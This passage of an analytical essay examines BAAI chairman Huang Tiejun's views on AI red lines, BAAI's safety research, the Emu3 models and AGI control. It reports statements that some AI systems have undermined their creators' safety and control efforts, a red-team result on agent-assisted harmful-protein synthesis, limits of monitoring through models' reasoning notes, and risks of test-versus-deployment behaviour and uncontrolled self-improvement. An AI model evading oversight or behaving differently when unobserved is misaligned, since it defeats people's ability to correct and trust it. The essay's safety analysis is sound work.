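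The next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement. Its participants proposed that national safety authorities agree on registering models, reporting incidents, and setting tripwires, meaning warning signs that would trigger a prepared response. Developers of models above a certain capability would have to present a strong safety case before release, with independent audits and monitoring afterwards. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says the safety case includes showing that a system won't cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Zhang HongJiang and Wang signed for BAAI, but Huang's name isn't on the list.

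Of the first four statements, Huang signed only the one from Beijing. The July 2025 statement from Shanghai has no signatory from BAAI. The local partners this time were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the change may have more to do with the host city than with anyone's opinions. The fifth meeting was in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Russell in its account of the signing but doesn't mention Huang, so it is unclear whether he signed.

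The later statements also suggest that AI systems were already approaching the red lines. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. This comes close to the deception line, though that line concerns consistent rather than occasional deception. According to the London statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and some could carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks.

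The cyberattack line forbids an ability, so systems like these seem to cross it unless their attacks still need substantial human direction. The London statement also reports that people can plan virology experiments substantially better with AI than with the internet alone. That isn't the same as designing a weapon, but the third line was meant to catch this kind of help early. Two years after the Beijing statement, the scientists were mostly asking governments to limit the damage, for example by delaying the release of dangerous models and restricting who can use them.

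### BAAI's own safety work

Logogram's main criticism of Huang is that his institute, BAAI, doesn't practise what he recommends. He wants stronger defences, but BAAI has not been a major producer of research on AI safety and security. By contrast, Logogram credits the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also state-backed, with one of the largest and best clusters of safety research in China, including much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. State backing therefore doesn't explain BAAI's lower output.

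Logogram gives no budget figures, and BAAI has contributed in other ways. Its annual conference in June 2023 included a forum on AI safety and alignment, where both Altman and Hinton spoke. Nine months later it helped bring the red-lines meeting to Beijing. Few Chinese institutions could have attracted the same people. Meetings like these can persuade officials and introduce researchers to each other, but they don't make models safer unless somebody does the research they call for. They can also improve an institution's reputation. When the United States put BAAI on a trade blacklist in March 2025, the institute defended itself partly by pointing to its international dialogues on AI safety, according to Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*.

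The best evidence of such research is an agent that BAAI presented in June 2026. 智东西's fuller description is of a tool for discovering risks, though in one place it calls the tool a harmful-protein identification agent, which sounds like a defence. BAAI ran a red-team experiment, in which researchers play the attacker, and found that an AI agent could help someone search for harmful proteins, obtain them and synthesize them. The institute said it would soon publish a test report.

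This is the kind of testing the Beijing statement called for, and it bears directly on the red line on weapons. If the result holds up, it is also bad news, because BAAI has demonstrated a dangerous capability but has not yet built a defense against it. How much the result adds depends on details the announcement left out, such as how dangerous the proteins were and how much the agent helped beyond what a biologist could do with a search engine.

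One project doesn't refute Logogram's criticism. BAAI says its purpose is to do what universities can't and companies won't, and a good deal of safety research fits that description. Universities often lack the computing power to study the largest models, and a company that finds its own product dangerous has a reason to keep quiet. Given its stated purpose, BAAI should be doing much more safety research.

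## The 2026 statements that AGI is partly here and cannot be fully controlled

In early 2026 *Nature* published a paper from BAAI on a model called Emu3, and Huang discussed it with the Chinese outlet The Intellectual. In an English version of the interview, Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said that people had found the path to AGI. He had expected a different one. His 2015 essay and the 2021 paper both drew on the brain for a design, but he now credited next-token prediction and the Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

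### One sequence for words, pictures and movements

Given the words "the cup fell off the", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, then

*error* = −log *p*

The error is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the error would have been slightly smaller. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

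Good guesses depend on context. Older methods gave each word one fixed set of numbers, so "bank" had the same representation in a sentence about a river as in one about money. A Transformer calculates how much weight to give each earlier token in the sequence, however far back it is. Huang's example is *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century novel whose clues connect across dozens of chapters.

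The method works on any sequence, so the tokens needn't be words. *Emu3.5* (BAAI's Emu3.5 team, 2025) describes how the successor to Emu3 handles pictures. A separate network converts each 16-by-16-pixel square into one of 131,072 visual tokens. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture becomes 4,096 tokens, a quarter of what Emu3 needed. The model has a single vocabulary for the visual tokens and about 152,000 text tokens, so it can follow a caption with a picture or a picture with a caption.

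Robot movements also get their own tokens, so an instruction, a camera image and an arm movement form one sequence, and the model controls the robot by predicting what comes next. Huang told The Intellectual, without giving scores, that this version of Emu3 did as well as specialist robotics models on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm must carry out several instructions in a row. He also said that Emu3 matched leading models at interpreting and generating images without using diffusion, the usual method for generating images, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

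That last claim fits Emu3 better than its successor, Emu3.5, which has 34.1 billion parameters and learned from about 13 trillion tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from internet videos. Its developers report that it generates and edits pictures about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Predicting 4,096 tokens one at a time is slow, so they used a form of diffusion to adapt the trained model to predict a picture's tokens in parallel, which made it about 20 times faster. They also added an optional diffusion network that sharpens faces and lettering, and another that turns still frames into continuous video. Emu3.5 still acquired most of its abilities through next-token prediction, so Huang's main point still holds.

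### Is this the path?

Huang argues that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future. An animal uses experience to decide whether to flee, and people use past data to predict economic trends. If prediction is the core of intelligence, a method that can learn to predict any sequence should lead to general intelligence.

The argument is incomplete, because predicting what will happen isn't the same as deciding what to do about it. Someone with a perfect weather forecast still has to decide whether to cancel a picnic. A model can get around this by predicting what a competent person would do next, but then it is mostly imitating. BAAI's own Emu3.5 team went beyond prediction by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, after the main training.

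BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, seemed to go further at the institute's June conference, where he called the move from tokens to physical states a major paradigm shift for AI. Jia (贾, 2026), in *智源研究院院长王仲远*, reports his example of a sealed bottle of water and a full cup of coffee beside a table. People know that if they fall, the bottle will land with a thud and the coffee will spill everywhere, but current models don't predict such things well.

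This can be reconciled with the path the chairman announced a few months earlier, though it sounds as if the president had abandoned it. A model that represents physical states as tokens predicts the next state by predicting the next tokens, and the Emu3.5 team describes its model in exactly these terms. The remaining question is whether the tokens preserve enough information about the world.

There are reasons to doubt it. Each visual token is one of 131,072 possibilities, or 17 bits of information, while the raw colours of its square take up 6,144 bits. Most of that detail is redundant, but some of it might matter to a robot holding the cup. The training data also leaves out most of the motion. The team kept an average of 0.27 frames per second from its 63 million videos, or about one every four seconds, and a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table. The frames will usually show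 the cup before the fall and the puddle after it, so the model can learn that one follows the other without learning much about falling.

Huang accepts that existing data isn't good enough. He told The Intellectual that language data is running out but scaling can continue, because models could also learn from scientific experiments and measurements of molecules. In June he told 智东西 that static datasets were no longer enough, and that robots need live data from interaction, for example from people wearing smart glasses at work. So when he says the path has been found, he means the method, since much of the data needed to extend it to the physical world doesn't exist yet.

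### What he counts as AGI

In the same interview with The Intellectual, Huang said that AGI already exists to some extent. He thinks today's models qualify if AGI means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks, as people do, and he added that they are more capable than many humans. If it means AI with self-awareness, he thinks it either doesn't exist yet or remains an open question.

The distinction is useful, and much clearer than the 2021 paper's use of "consciousness". Huang's history of the term "AGI" is less reliable. He said that the term, as proposed in the 1990s, assumed self-awareness. But Mark Gubrud, who is usually credited with first using it, in 1997, wrote that such systems did not have to be conscious, so the looser definition does not weaken the original.

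This definition also matters more for risk. By Huang's own account, the capable kind of AGI has arrived, so someone who hears that "real" AGI is still missing might wrongly conclude that the dangers are too.

### The aeroplane and the theory of flight

Some researchers argue that models nobody can explain don't count as general intelligence. Huang called this a bookish attitude. Like Wang Jian of Alibaba Cloud, he pointed to the aeroplane, where the engineering came before the science, and he thinks AI can develop in the same order. He doesn't want understanding to be a precondition, though he isn't against it. He said that if people insisted on a complete theory first, they might not build AI in 300 years, and added that he used to think that way himself.

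This is a convincing reply to the sceptics. People can test whether a model can translate a contract or write a program, and it would be strange to deny the result because nobody can explain it. Jia reports that Wang Jian put the point more carefully, saying that progress alternates between understanding and building.

The analogy is much weaker as a guide to safety. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing everyone on board. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers then changed how they built aircraft. Engineers did build jet airliners before they fully understood how they could fail, and people died as a result. But this approach only worked because the failure was obvious and the authorities could ground the fleet and be sure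 it stayed grounded.

None of these conditions is certain to hold for advanced AI. A system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, as the 2021 paper warned, and if people lose control of it, they can't take it out of use. Huang's order, in which building comes before understanding, is fine for a translation program, because people can notice and correct its mistakes. But where the first serious failure might be irreversible, at least some of the understanding has to come first.

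OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, draws a gloomier conclusion than Huang from the same facts. According to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), Pachocki wrote in September that researchers grow modern AI more than they design it. Huang made a similar point when he compared generative AI to the evolution of life. But Pachocki added that no laboratory has really solved how to monitor such systems or align them, meaning get them to pursue the aims people intend.

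### Twenty years, or two or three

Huang's forecasts are hard to compare because they are about different things. In 2024, according to Logogram, he expected that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as people do, match all their abilities, and work orders of magnitude faster. The deadline would be about 2044, close to the date in his 2015 essay. His 2026 statement that general AI partly exists doesn't contradict this forecast, since a model can be general without being able to do everything.

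In June 2026 Huang told 智东西 that robots might match people at everyday work within two or three years. He meant the common sense of a manual worker, not the knowledge of a scientist. Such a robot would have to understand that things break when they fall and use far less energy. He thinks it should react to what changes, as his spiking camera does, instead of processing 30 full pictures every second. A model of the world down to atoms and proteins would take much longer.

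If he is right about robots, much of the 2024 forecast would come true by about 2029. He either expects the rest to take another 15 years or has changed his date to an earlier one without saying so.

Wang Zhongyuan was more cautious that month. In Phoenix Technology's *对话智源王仲远* (2026), he says that today's robot models passively carry out tasks in a single setting and that large-scale use is a long way off. He thinks it may take three to five years just to collect enough data. Both men might be right, since a prototype could reach human level well before robots are common. But Huang also said that much of the work on making robots efficient had only just begun, which makes two years look very optimistic.

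### The "rational world"

On 12 June 2026, the first day of the BAAI conference, Huang and Wang Jian talked on stage for nearly 40 minutes. One topic was how to keep AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, under control and ensure that they benefit humanity. Huang said that words like "control" and "ensure" were probably unrealistic.

Sina Finance's *北大教授黄铁军* (2026) reports his reasoning. He expects each person to have many agents, which will deal with each other and with other people's agents. He said such a world needs a shared basis, and proposed reason. In response to complaints that agents are black boxes that don't show how they reach an answer, he pointed out that the human brain is a black box too. Patients still ask a doctor why she recommends an operation, and he thinks people will question agents in the same way. In medicine and other safety-critical areas, he said, open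 discussion should reach a definite conclusion before anyone acts.

Asking for reasons works best when the listener can check them independently. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. When a doctor points to a scan, a second doctor can look at it too. In such cases people don't need to know what happened inside the system that gave the reasons. This is a strength of Huang's proposal, and it could catch many honest mistakes.

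Asking a system for its reasons helps much less if the system has bad aims. A fraudster can give excellent reasons for an investment, and the victim's mistake is to judge the reasons instead of the motive. An agent that reasons better than the people questioning it could make almost anything sound sensible. People cope with being unable to see inside each other's minds partly because they share the same basic needs, can take each other to court, and know from long experience how others behave. They don't have that experience with agents.

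Whitfield Diffie, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who also spoke that morning, offered a stricter version of the idea. According to 智东西, he argued that engineers should write down exactly what a program must do and then prove mathematically that it does so. He expects AI to help produce the proofs. People could then check the proof instead of trusting the machine, at least for properties someone can define precisely, such as "never open this valve while the pump is running." A rule like "don't harm people" is much harder to define. Diffie also predicted that machine intelligence would surpass humans and run the world by 2050, so he evidently didn't think proofs would keep people in charge.

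Wang Jian agreed with Huang about control. Jia quotes him as saying that people can certainly solve problems they have created. This is not true in general, since people caused the extinction of the dodo and have not reversed it. Wang made a better point when he said that trying to understand unexplained systems could teach people something about intelligence.

Huang ended by comparing humanity to a parent and AI to its child. He said the two have conflicts but can't be separated, and that the child can reach parts of the universe that the parent can't. Wang Jian answered that people are themselves children of nature and shouldn't be too arrogant, and that humans had also feared fire when they first used it. Jia presents this reply as an addition to Huang's view, while Ren (任, 2026), in *智源黄铁军*, writes that Wang Jian didn't fully agree. Ren's reading seems a little closer to Wang's words,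 since someone who was happy to see humanity as the parent would be unlikely to warn against arrogance.

The comparison is also less reassuring than Huang may have intended. Parents do give up control, but their children have inherited human instincts and grown up under human laws. Children also normally outlive their parents and take over from them.

### The next day

Huang sounded far more confident when he spoke to reporters on 13 June. According to 智东西, which edited his answers, he was asked about robots in unpredictable situations and said that BAAI would never let machines act as they pleased and that their behaviour had to stay within a framework of rules. He said that people could monitor everything a machine perceived and did, that its intentions would be completely transparent, and that people could step in at every stage, as if stopping a person before he acted. He also said that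 machines wouldn't develop deep ideas such as attacking someone of their own accord.

Huang's remarks on Saturday are difficult to reconcile with those he made on Friday. He said that a machine's intentions were fully visible, although he had described agents as black boxes the day before. He also said that machines need safeguards because they lack human reason and a sense of the law, whereas on Friday he had wanted people and agents to live together in a "rational world".

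The remarks are consistent if he was talking about agents in general on Friday and only about robots on Saturday. A robot has a body, a battery and a limited number of joints, so engineers can cap the force of its arm or fence it off without understanding its reasoning. An agent on the internet can make purchases, write code and pass on tasks to other agents, which makes it much harder to contain. He could therefore believe that builders can restrict one robot but that nobody can guarantee how a society of millions of agents will turn out.

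This explains the difference in tone but not the claim about intentions. Huang's Saturday answer also covered agents that act in the physical world, and the robots he wants would be harder to interpret than many existing ones. He told the same reporters that current systems often join separate models for vision, language and action, whereas BAAI wants a single model to do everything. Engineers can inspect what separate models pass to one another, but a single model removes some of those checkpoints.

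Perhaps by "intention" he meant only the next planned movement. A model that predicts the next state could show a supervisor its prediction before the motors start, and software could block a dangerous movement. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show why the robot was doing something or where a series of harmless-looking movements was leading. Engineers can record every number inside a model, but nobody has worked out how to infer a motive from them.

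Developers have tried to learn about a language model's motives by reading the working notes it writes before it answers. According to 观察者网's account of Pachocki's essay, this method is becoming less dependable because a new model's reasoning is increasingly mixed up with calls to outside tools, conversations with different people, and work shared with thousands of other agents. This makes it harder for people to keep the notes separate. Complete transparency seems to be a research goal that no advanced system has reached in 2026.

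Huang also told the reporters that consciousness in the narrow human sense hadn't appeared, but that AI already behaved in some ways as if it were conscious. This is a modest claim, because models learn from text that conscious people wrote and would probably sound like them whether or not they were conscious themselves. He added that until AI has awareness, nobody can call a piece of research entirely the work of AI, because a person still has to choose the question. But software can already generate a list of questions and pick one without awareness.

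That makes his remark about self-evolution more worrying. He thinks AI can improve itself but people cannot control the process, and he doesn't tie this to consciousness, which the 2021 paper listed as a source of risk. The Beijing red line would allow self-improvement with human approval and help. If Huang is right, people could approve the first step without being able to control the later ones, which is a good reason to withhold approval. He drew a milder conclusion and warned against exaggerating the danger.

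His reason for optimism was that AI needs electricity and people need food, so the two might coexist rationally. But different needs don't prevent conflict. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest to grow palm oil, even though they don't live on the wild fruit that orangutans eat. Power stations and data centres also take up land and water, so an AI system that tried to get much more electricity could harm people even if it had no use for their food.
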